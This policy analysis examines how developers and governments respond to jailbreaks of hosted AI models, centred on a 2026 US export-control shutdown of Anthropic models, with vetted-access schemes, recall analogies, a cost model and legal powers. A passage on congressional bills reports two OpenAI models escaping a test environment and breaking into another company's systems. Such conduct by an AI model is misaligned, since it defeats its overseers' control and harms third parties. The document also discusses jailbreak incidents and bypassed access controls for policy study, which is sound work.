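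Anthropic offers some of Mythos 5's abilities more widely through a narrower product. Since August 2026, business customers have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through a tool called Claude Security, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot prompt the model directly, which makes it much harder to use it for anything else. But a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker, so the arrangement still relies on customers scanning only their own code. A customer could instead download open-source code that runs on other people's computers and scan that.

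A proposed US law, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require certain powerful AI systems to support throttling and suspension as well as shutdown, according to TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*.

### Vetted access

User-based restrictions are the most developed, especially in cybersecurity. An analyst told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI's identity checks verified organisations, not each person who used their accounts. By late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had several levels of approved access.

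Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced the company's current scheme in October. Anthropic's general models block most security work, but approved customers get looser safeguards depending on their work.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids |
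| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently slower | None |

Anthropic still prohibits approved users at every level from extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, and its biology safeguards stay in place. It also keeps customers' data by default to check for misuse. If an organisation using the API exceeds its limit on approved users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

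OpenAI says that after it approves an organisation for Daybreak, an administrator must turn on the looser safeguards for particular users or projects. In the coding app, the user must then switch them on for a request. An approved organisation's ordinary work therefore stays under the standard safeguards. Daybreak has two levels, Blue and Red. Blue is enough to reduce refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red.

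These schemes give a developer more choices when it receives a jailbreak report. If a technique works only on accounts with Red Team Access, the developer can suspend that access level and keep the others open. In June 2026 Anthropic had fewer choices, and the government chose a restriction that matched none of them.

### Named organisations and unknown nationalities

Anthropic suspended both models for everyone in June because it could not check users' nationality. The identity checks it has introduced since then would not fully solve the problem. Anthropic accepts a driving licence from individual applicants, but a US licence does not prove citizenship. A foreign passport is not conclusive either, because US export rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens. For organisations, Anthropic checks the registration and the person applying, which does not establish every employee's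 nationality. Even the quickest review has a two-day target, while the order took effect immediately.

Many people also use a model through another company's app, so the model's developer may never learn who they are. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that these indirect users might be hard to identify. NHTSA had a much easier task when it sorted cars by climate, because American states keep registration records.

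Anthropic could enforce the Mythos 5 restriction of 26 June because it only had to know which accounts belonged to the permitted institutions. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the government allowed access for more than 100 named US institutions, including their foreign employees. In effect, the government stopped asking about each person's nationality and relied on the institutions to control their own staff.

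That restriction still had a significant drawback. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier in June. Some of the firms left out were presumably defending equally important systems.

If a provider cannot identify the group an order targets, it has to restrict a wider one. The June order covered only foreign nationals, but in practice it cut off Americans as well. Before writing such an order, officials should ask the provider which groups it can separate immediately. Providers can usually separate accounts, organisations, model versions and access routes, but they can separate tasks less reliably and nationalities hardly at all.

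Developers could start collecting proof of nationality in case another order requires it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to evaluate whether they need such controls. They may be reasonable for a small group of users with access to dangerous abilities. But collecting passports from everyone, including people who only want help with an email, would take away a lot of privacy to prepare for a rule that may never return.

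### Who loses access

Even for security work, identity checks exclude some legitimate users. Anthropic requires a government photo ID from individual applicants and may ask for a live selfie. Some people who find jailbreaks work under pseudonyms and will not want to provide either. An ID check also doesn't reveal what someone intends to do. It mainly helps by making it harder for a banned user to return and easier to investigate a user who causes harm.

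Small security firms must meet more requirements than well-known ones to apply for Red Team Access. A firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and evidence of recent work. Individuals cannot apply, and OpenAI does not accept individual applicants for Daybreak Red either. A freelancer who tests a small hospital's network may therefore have weaker tools than a bank's security team, although the hospital probably needs more help.

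The rules have a reason, since a criminal can set up a company much more easily than build a record of real security work. Anthropic offers its lowest level to independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software, and has promised $35 million in credits to help secure such software. But neither gives a freelancer permission to write exploits for an authorised test.

Foreign users depend on decisions made in Washington. Semafor reported that this frustrated European officials in June. On the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the US administration. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press story, quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Anthropic still reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US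 government, so a European power company that wanted that access to test its own grid would need a review involving American officials.

### Stolen accounts and resellers

The more a developer relies on approved accounts, the more valuable those accounts become to attackers. In another invented case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company considers keeping its model available to approved customers during a wave of jailbreaks. It decides to shut the model down completely because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

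Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that an unauthorised group gained access in April 2026 to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that access and leaked information to guess where the model was, bypassing the list of approved organisations. The group had reportedly used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyber attacks.

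Developers have since tightened their account security. From September 2026, OpenAI required individual members of its vetted programme to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Passkeys make it much harder to steal an account with a fake login page, but they do not stop an approved employee from misusing the model. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect vetting to prevent all misuse, so it keeps other safeguards in place.

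Resellers create a different weakness, because the developer may need their cooperation to enforce a restriction. Anthropic currently offers its vetted programme on Amazon Bedrock only to organisations with an exemption from its data rules, because Bedrock does not support the required human review. Customers of one of Google's cloud services must turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use. A developer that has not arranged for human review or data sharing in advance may have to cut off a whole reseller to stop a few of its customers.

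The same problem arises when an approved customer builds the model into its own product. OpenAI does not let Daybreak customers pass on their access, and directs those who want to serve outside users to a separate partner programme. Anthropic will consider products that return only a finished result, such as a security alert. It does not yet accept applications for products that let the customer's users prompt the model with looser safeguards, because it would have to rely on the customer to know who those users are.

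## Withdrawing the model, and how the three responses compare

A developer that can't fix a jailbreak quickly or confine it to an identifiable group can still withdraw the model. Car regulators almost never go that far. American law stops dealers from delivering a defective new car, but once somebody owns the car, NHTSA relies mostly on warnings.

### Stop-sale rules

Dealers call the ban on delivering unrepaired new cars a "stop sale". It applies to every safety recall, including minor ones, so it doesn't mean the car is unusually dangerous. The manufacturer has a financial reason to end a stop sale quickly. *Safety Recalls*, a 2016 guide from the National Automobile Dealers Association, explains that the manufacturer must pay the dealer at least 1% of the car's wholesale price for each month the dealer waits for parts or instructions.

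Rental companies have 24 hours from receiving a recall notice to stop renting affected cars, or 48 hours if the notice covers more than 5,000 cars in their fleet. Under the U.S. Code, if no repair is ready but the manufacturer has specified a temporary change that removes the danger, the company can make that change and keep renting the car. Enforcement has been light. NHTSA fined the car-sharing company Zipcar $300,000 in its first case against a rental company over recalled cars, and deferred half of the fine.

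Federal law does not stop dealers from selling a used car with an unrepaired defect. The *Used Car Safety Recall Repair Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would change this. Tennessee lets dealers sell recalled used cars if they tell the buyer about the recall, except when the car is under a stop-sale order or a warning not to drive it. The Center for Public Integrity's *Buyer Beware* describes those exceptions as rare.

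A dealer can therefore sell a used car but not a new one with the same defect. But a ban on new deliveries doesn't take a car from anyone who already depends on it. An AI developer could similarly stop accepting new accounts while continuing to serve existing customers. This wouldn't stop an attacker who already has an account, but it would make account bans more effective, because a banned attacker couldn't open another.

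### "Do not drive" and "park outside"

Manufacturers issue a "do not drive" warning with NHTSA when a defect makes even a short trip too dangerous. Owners should park the car and have it towed to a dealer. According to Auto Remarketing's *Carfax data shows ‘Do Not Drive’ recalls up 65% since last summer*, about 725,000 vehicles were under such warnings in 2025.

The hazards behind these warnings are severe and fairly likely to occur. In 2016 NHTSA urged the owners of about 313,000 older Honda and Acura cars not to drive them except to a dealer for repair. Laboratory tests had shown that up to half of their Takata air bag inflators could burst when they deployed. NHTSA has still not ordered a recall of the ARC inflators, and it estimates their chance of bursting on deployment at one in 192,829.

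"Park outside" warnings are for cars that may catch fire after being switched off. TechSpot reports 17 recalls with this warning in the first seven months of 2026, covering about 1.7 million vehicles. The causes included faults in batteries, wiring and seat motors. Owners of more than 320,000 Jeep plug-in hybrids also had to stop charging them until they were repaired.

Even this milder warning can be hard to follow. People in apartment buildings may have only an enclosed garage to park in. Thieves often targeted some Hyundais, so parking them outside reduced the risk of a house fire but raised the risk of theft.

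Both warnings are uncommon. NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) shows that manufacturers recalled about 153 million vehicles from 2021 to 2025. Together, the two warnings covered about 9.5 million of these, or 6%, and about half of those came from a single year. Most other owners could keep driving as usual while they waited for a repair. For about a fifth of the recalled vehicles, the manufacturer took more than six months to offer a final repair.

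An owner can also ignore a warning. When NHTSA compiled its figures, manufacturers had repaired an average of only about 73% of the vehicles in each 2024 recall. The developer of a hosted model can cut off every user within hours, so withdrawal removes much more of the risk than a warning does. But it also overrides users with good reasons to accept the risk, such as a hospital in the middle of fixing its network.

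### Buybacks

If a manufacturer chooses to repair a car and does not do so adequately within a reasonable time, it must replace the car or refund the price less depreciation. More than 60 days after the owner brings the car in normally counts as too long.

In 2022 Toyota found that the wheels could come off its new electric bZ4X. It told owners to stop driving the car, and when the repair took months to develop, it offered to buy the cars back. In a 2015 settlement with NHTSA over a series of mishandled recalls, Fiat Chrysler agreed to offer buybacks for Ram pickup trucks with an unrepaired suspension defect. Both companies offered buybacks only after failing to provide a timely repair, and owners could choose whether to accept.

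### Cruise in 2023

The closest vehicle case to the Fable 5 shutdown involved Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023, after one of the taxis collided with a fire engine, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated, and Cruise agreed.

On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. The software had misclassified the frontal collision as a side collision, and it was designed to move the car out of traffic after a side collision.

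Cruise met the DMV the next day and played a video of the crash. The DMV later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not mention what happened next. The DMV said it learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had tried to play all of it, but that a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly. The firm also found that nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging.

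On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test cars with a person at the wheel, and the DMV told the company what it had to do to apply for reinstatement. Two days later Cruise paused its driverless service in every city. In November it recalled 950 cars and changed the software. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

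The hazard alone might have justified a suspension, since dragging an injured person is a severe harm and nobody knew at first how often it could happen. But Cruise had a software fix within about five weeks. After the fire-engine crash, when the department still trusted Cruise's information, the department had asked only for a smaller fleet.

The withheld information probably made the difference. The DMV depended on Cruise for data about its cars. If a company leaves out the worst part of a crash, officials cannot know what else it has left out or whether to believe what it says about a repair. The recall fixed the software, but Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service. In 2024 it paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports. It also paid $500,000 that year after admitting that it had given federal investigators a false report. General Motors stopped funding the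 taxi business that December, citing the cost and growing competition, so the crash and the lost trust don't fully explain why the service ended.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Targeted restrictions and patches depend on the developer's logs and tests, so a regulator that catches a developer hiding evidence has a good reason to choose a broader measure. In June 2026 the US administration clearly distrusted Anthropic. Anthropic disputed how much the jailbreak mattered, but nobody has shown publicly that the company concealed it. Distrust from an earlier political quarrel is a poor reason for withdrawal, because it is not evidence that anyone is in danger.

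### What the Fable 5 shutdown cost

Fable 5 was offline for almost 19 days. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access. The Next Web reported that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built Fable 5 into their work.

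These reports may overstate how much anyone had come to rely on Fable 5. It had been on sale for three days, and Anthropic's older models kept working. Most customers lost only the difference between Fable 5 and the next best model they could use. The same order a year later could have done much more damage. O'Brien and colleagues made a similar point in 2023 about Microsoft's chatbot Tay and Meta's Galactica. Microsoft pulled Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive messages, and Meta pulled Galactica after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for many people to build anything important on it.

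Losing Mythos 5 was probably worse for its users, because Anthropic's partners had been using an earlier version since April. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that many allied governments were already using Mythos to find vulnerabilities in critical systems. Attackers can still exploit any flaw that defenders fail to find, so the shutdown may have increased the risk of cyber attacks it was meant to reduce, as the signatories of the June open letter warned. Nobody has published a count of the flaws that went unfixed.

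Fortune (2026) wrote that businesses outside the United States also learned that Washington could cut off, without warning or appeal, a tool they used every day. Maldonado expects careful buyers to split their work between suppliers and hesitate before using the best American models for anything critical, which she calls a tax on productivity. Some customers may move to Chinese open-weight models, which no American authority can switch off. Maldonado gives no figures for how many have done so, and the shutdown was short enough that many customers may have waited. But if withdrawal pushes people towards models with weaker safeguards, it also moves some of the risk to those models.

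Allied governments reacted angrily. Britain sought an exemption and did not get one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials had not meant to target Britain or Europe, and wanted to make Anthropic withdraw the models while they assessed what the models could do. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug any infrastructure they control. The European Commission had announced a plan to reduce its dependence on foreign technology nine days before the order, so the shutdown strengthened an effort already under way. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that such control might give the United States more leverage in the short term but lead allies to rely less on American AI later.

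The administration evidently understood the danger of depending on an AI system that its supplier can disable. A week before the order, it issued a national security memorandum requiring that no company be able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to disable an AI system that American forces rely on. Just Security points out that the government then made Anthropic do almost exactly that to allied governments.

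### When withdrawal is the right response

Other industries use emergency shutdowns routinely. Nuclear reactors, stock exchanges and lifts all have ways to stop immediately when continuing could be disastrous. Their operators accept some unnecessary stops to avoid a failure they could not undo.

The best reason to withdraw an AI model is that leaving it available can cause permanent harm, while the harm from withdrawing it is mostly temporary. If a jailbreak gives people working instructions for a dangerous pathogen, the developer cannot take the instructions back, and a few days of exposure may be enough for them to spread. If withdrawing the model turns out to be a mistake, the developer can restore access, though some of the damage to users will remain.

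Withdrawal is also easier to justify if the developer has no quick fix, because nobody can get dangerous output from the model while the developer works on one. In the shutdown that O'Brien and colleagues imagined, attackers use another company's leaked model to find new ways past the filters faster than the developer can block them, and obtain a method for making airborne rabies. During the shutdown, the developer moves safety-critical customers to weaker systems or human operators. It uses a copy of the leaked model to train better defences, tests them and then restores the service.

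Waiting does more harm when attackers are already exploiting the model, but the developer should first try closing the accounts involved. It needs to go further only if the attackers keep returning through new or stolen accounts, or if it cannot tell them apart from ordinary users.

If a provider refuses to act, a government has few choices, because it cannot retrain the company's classifier from outside. It can, however, order the company to stop offering the model. Sacks's account of June 2026, in which Amodei refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5, is an argument for withdrawal on these grounds. The argument would be strong if the jailbreak had been dangerous, but a provider's refusal to fix a trivial problem does not justify shutting down its service.

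Irreversible harm should weigh the most. Without it, the other three conditions usually justify a targeted restriction at most, or a fine for the company. On the public evidence, the Fable 5 case clearly met only one condition, because Anthropic needed about two weeks to build the new classifier. The company could probably have blocked nearly all security work in the meantime. The technique had produced minor, already known flaws, and nobody has reported criminals using it.

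An open-weight model cannot be withdrawn after its release, so Maldonado concludes that it has to be evaluated before publication. She also argues that the government should show that people cannot already get the same capability from open-weight or foreign systems before it restricts a hosted American model. That is a sensible default, but it should not be absolute, because a hosted model that millions of people already use may make a dangerous capability much easier to reach than an obscure download does.

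### The three responses side by side

| | Partial mitigation | Targeted restriction | Full withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | Hours for a stricter setting, weeks for a well-tested classifier | Hours if the developer can already separate the group, otherwise weeks | Hours |
| Risk removed | The reported technique and some variants | Most misuse through the restricted accounts or functions | All misuse of the hosted service, but none through other models or stolen copies |
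| Benefit lost | More false alarms | Legitimate work by the restricted group | Everything the model does better than its substitutes |
| Reversibility | Easy, though loosening the filter may let the technique work again | Easy technically, but the developer may have to check customers one by one | Easy technically, but some customers may not return |
| Enforceability | Good, if outsiders can test the fix | Depends on identifying users and on resellers cooperating | Very good for hosted models, impossible for released open weights |
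| Information needed | How the technique works and which variants also work | Which versions, users and functions it affects | Little about the technique, but a sound estimate of how bad the harm could be |

Someone with the authority to withdraw a model can do so after hearing a brief summary of the jailbreak, whereas patching it requires a detailed understanding. Withdrawal is therefore easiest to choose at the start of an incident, when the evidence is weakest. An official who withdraws a model on little information should start collecting the rest immediately, because the decision to restore the model will depend on it.

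### A rough comparison of costs

A simple calculation can show when each response makes sense. Let *h* be the harm expected per day if nobody acts. Let *s* be the share of that harm for which attackers could not get the same help elsewhere, *f* the share of it that a response fails to stop, and *b* the benefit that users lose per day. Over *d* days, the cost of a response is:

(*h* × *s* × *f* + *b*) × *d*

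The comparison needs to cover the same period for all the responses. Otherwise a two-day patch would look less harmful than a two-week restriction simply because nobody counted the harm after the second day.

The following numbers are invented. A mild jailbreak causes $1 million of expected harm per day, but attackers could get 90% of the help elsewhere, so *h* × *s* is $100,000. A severe jailbreak causes $500 million of expected harm per day, and attackers could get only 20% of the help elsewhere, so *h* × *s* is $400 million.

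| Response | Share of harm it fails to stop | Benefit lost per day | Daily cost, mild jailbreak | Daily cost, severe jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 100% | $0 | $100,000 | $400 million |
| Partial mitigation | 20% | $50,000 | $70,000 | $80 million |
| Targeted restriction | 5% | $500,000 | $505,000 | $20.5 million |
| Full withdrawal | 0% | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |

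For the mild jailbreak, the patch is the cheapest response. It costs just under $1 million over 14 days, while withdrawal costs $140 million. For the severe jailbreak, withdrawal still costs $140 million, but the patch costs about $1.1 billion because it fails to prevent a fifth of a very large harm.

With these numbers, doing nothing is cheapest when *h* × *s* is below $62,500 per day. A patch is cheapest from there to $3 million, a targeted restriction from $3 million to $190 million, and withdrawal above that. If the developer has no workable targeted restriction, withdrawal becomes cheaper than the patch at about $50 million. A developer that can separate its users in advance can therefore keep its model running through much more serious incidents.

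The Fable 5 dispute was largely about *s*. Anthropic's tests suggested that *s* was close to zero for the tasks in Amazon's report. Officials who believed no other model came close to Mythos would have put it near 100%. In the severe example, reducing *s* from 80% to 10% lowers *h* × *s* to $50 million. A targeted restriction then costs about $3 million per day while withdrawal costs $10 million, so two people who disagree only about *s* could choose different responses.

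A developer can also combine responses. Suppose it withdraws the severely jailbroken model for three days and returns it with a classifier that misses 1% of the harm. The first three days cost $30 million and each of the remaining 11 costs about $4 million. The total is about $75 million, roughly half the cost of staying offline for the full two weeks. It often makes more sense to withdraw a model while preparing a better fix than to rely on withdrawal alone.

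The formula leaves out a lot. It treats every day of a shutdown the same, although a technique may spread quickly after someone posts it, and customers who leave during a long shutdown may not come back. It also counts defenders' loss of access as a lost benefit, although that loss may cause new harm by leaving flaws unfixed. Damage to allies' trust is even harder to estimate, and much of it may come from the way a government acts, however long the shutdown lasts.

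The formula's most serious weakness is that it works with averages. Suppose a jailbreak creates a one in 100,000 chance per day of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, and attackers could not get the same help elsewhere. The expected harm is $100 million per day, so under the formula the targeted restriction, at $5.5 million per day, is better than withdrawal, at $10 million. But the restriction still leaves a one in two million chance of catastrophe per day, and nobody can estimate such small probabilities reliably. If the true chance were ten times higher, withdrawal would be much cheaper. Many people would also pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster from which society could not recover. A developer could allow for this by first ruling out any response that leaves the chance of a catastrophe above an agreed limit, then choosing the cheapest remaining one.

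## Who decides, and how a model returns to use

A developer can withdraw its own model whenever it chooses. A government needs legal authority to force a withdrawal, and in June 2026 Congress had passed no law granting that authority for AI models. The Commerce Department used export controls instead, which is why the order applied only to foreigners and was sent in a private letter.

### The export-control basis

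The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. This notice, known to lawyers as an "is informed" letter, takes effect immediately, without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that BIS had used the same tool to block sales of advanced chips to China. Formally, Lutnick's letter of 12 June did not ban anything, because Anthropic could apply for a licence to serve foreign users. But nobody had published what Anthropic would have to show to get one.

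According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a BIS regulation that lets the agency require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

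The most basic objection is that using Fable 5 may not be an export. The model stays on its servers, and a user abroad only sends prompts and receives answers. BIS said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that House members thought BIS did not already have that power.

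For foreigners inside the United States, the order depended on the "deemed export" rule, which covers only the release of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Commerce could reply that a foreign company can train its own model on Fable's answers, so access gives away some of the technology. But the rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it, so it would be odd to treat a chat with Fable 5 more strictly.

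The order was also much wider than the stated risk. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but Lutnick restricted every foreign person, including staff at British hospitals. Mayer Brown describes this as unprecedented.

In a letter of 18 June, four House members from both parties questioned whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July Kessler told the House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that an "is informed" letter did not need one, S&P Global reported. Kessler may be right about such letters in general, but a letter that relies on the emerging-technology section may still have to follow that section's process.

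### The best defence of the order

Rozenshtein thought the legal basis was at least plausible. Export law covers information as well as goods, including information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If an answer from Fable 5 gave a foreign user the means to build a controlled cyber weapon, the answer could itself be controlled technology, and Anthropic would clearly have released it. This argument works whether or not access alone is an export. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

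The department could still argue that nobody can tell in advance which answers will be dangerous, so it had to stop foreign access until the safeguards were fixed. Loveless, an export lawyer, puts the practical case well in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. On this reading, a cautious official stops the possible export first and settles the technical merits later. Mayer Brown also accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

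This defence explains why an official might want to act quickly. It is less convincing as an argument that Congress gave BIS the power to do so, and no court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, confirms in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case after access returned. BIS can therefore send another developer the same kind of letter, and that developer will have no ruling to rely on.

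### How a recall order differs

| | NHTSA recall order | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Unreasonable risk to safety, which courts have interpreted since the 1970s | Unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence, new to AI models |
| Reasons | NHTSA publishes its evidence with an initial decision | A private letter without supporting facts, which Bloomberg published four days later |
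| Chance to respond | The manufacturer and the public can comment before the final decision | Phone calls on the day of the order |
| Court review | NHTSA must prove the defect and its link to safety | A challenger must show that the department exceeded its powers or broke the Constitution |
| Effect on users | They keep the car and get a free remedy | They lose the model |
| End of the order | The manufacturer provides the remedy | The Commerce Secretary decides |

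The difference in court review may matter most. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the general statute that lets courts review federal agencies' decisions. Legion could argue that BIS had no authority over remote access, but a company cannot use that statute to argue that BIS misjudged the evidence. Anthropic's main complaint was about the evidence. A carmaker in Anthropic's position could have made NHTSA prove in court that the defect was dangerous.

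BIS has a reason for secrecy that NHTSA usually lacks, since publishing a jailbreak would help attackers. But an agency can explain a decision without revealing the technique. It could describe the kind of output the jailbreak produced, say whether anyone had reproduced it, and name the other models it had tested for comparison. If BIS wants to control models this way again, it could also publish a general rule. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical abilities that concern it and list them in a temporary export-control category, so every developer would know the threshold.

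### Powers that exist in December 2026

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA director would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their cyber abilities.

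The section on this framework also states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing of new models. Lutnick's licence requirement did not strictly contradict this, because he relied on export law. But a developer who read the executive order in early June would hardly have expected a licence requirement the following week. Kessler has since made the framework sound less voluntary by telling the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow it.

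The executive order does not help much with a jailbreak found after release. Its framework covers the period before release, and the clearinghouse it created coordinates repairs to ordinary software flaws. The order also gives companies no rights they can enforce in court.

The European Commission has a more explicit power. Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU AI Act has allowed it to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a risk, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. In the Act, recalling an AI system can mean disabling it, so the word is closer to full withdrawal than to a vehicle recall. The process can run as follows:

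1. The Commission requests documents from the provider under Article 91.
2. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92. A scientific panel can prompt this with a formal alert.
3. The Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter.
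4. Otherwise, the Commission can request measures under Article 93.

A provider that ignores the request can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. In an emergency the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

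Under the Act, the Commission can require mitigation of a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, Article 93 sets no such condition for withdrawal, the harsher measure, which only has to meet the general requirement of being necessary and appropriate. A provider contesting a withdrawal would have to rely mostly on the wider EU principle that measures must be proportionate.

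American states mainly require transparency and reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted. In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. Neither law would probably require a developer to report a jailbreak that has not yet caused serious harm, so neither state would necessarily have learned of a report like Amazon's.

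### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several clearer powers since June.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would decide | The Homeland Security secretary, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence | The Commerce Secretary | Still under negotiation |
| Possible triggers | Loss of control, a model evading shutdown, or conduct causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Imminent risk of an incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A model judged unsafe |
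| Measures | Slowing the model, limiting access, suspension or shutdown | Restriction or suspension | Blocking release |

The details of the first bill come from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) and Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill's sponsors responded mainly to an incident in July, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. The bill applies less clearly to a jailbreak by a human user, unless it leads to deaths or major damage.

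The FRONTIER Act is more useful here because it sets out a procedure. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

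For weapons, the bill counts only help that is "not otherwise publicly available". This is close to capability gain, so Anthropic's tests on weaker models would have been relevant to whether an order was lawful. The Amazon finding, as Anthropic and Moussouris describe it, would have been far below the threshold.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That may not prevent a repeat of June. Lutnick's stated reason was diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could argue that this limit doesn't apply to an export-control letter issued on that ground.

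*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that three senators, including the majority leader, were negotiating a bill that would let companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. They had published no text by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Congress that month as far from agreement and the president as still opposed to regulation. None of these bills appears to have become law by early December.

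### Two proposed procedures

Officials could improve the process without waiting for a new law. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a permanent office for jailbreak reports. The office would test and grade each jailbreak, share the result across the government, and decide when publication is safe. The two agencies would meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders have the advantage.

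Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, focuses on how the government should treat the company. She argues that the company should get written notice, time to fix the problem and a way to appeal. If the fix failed, regulators would try narrower measures, such as extra safeguards on writing exploits or vetted access to the most capable models, before a shutdown. She points out that Mythos 5 returned to use under such an arrangement, so officials had a narrower option.

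| | CNAS | Center for Data Innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Getting the facts right | Treating the company fairly |
| First step | Government testers reproduce the jailbreak | The government tells the company about it in confidence |
| Time to fix | No set period | A defined period |
| Escalation | Stronger and faster responses for higher risk | Narrow measures before a shutdown |
| Appeal | None specified | Yes |

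The two proposals complement each other, because a company with a right of appeal still needs a reliable assessment to argue about, and government testers can make mistakes that only the company would notice. In June, the CNAS process would have officially determined whether weaker models could do the same work, and Maldonado's would have shown Anthropic that finding before the order took effect.

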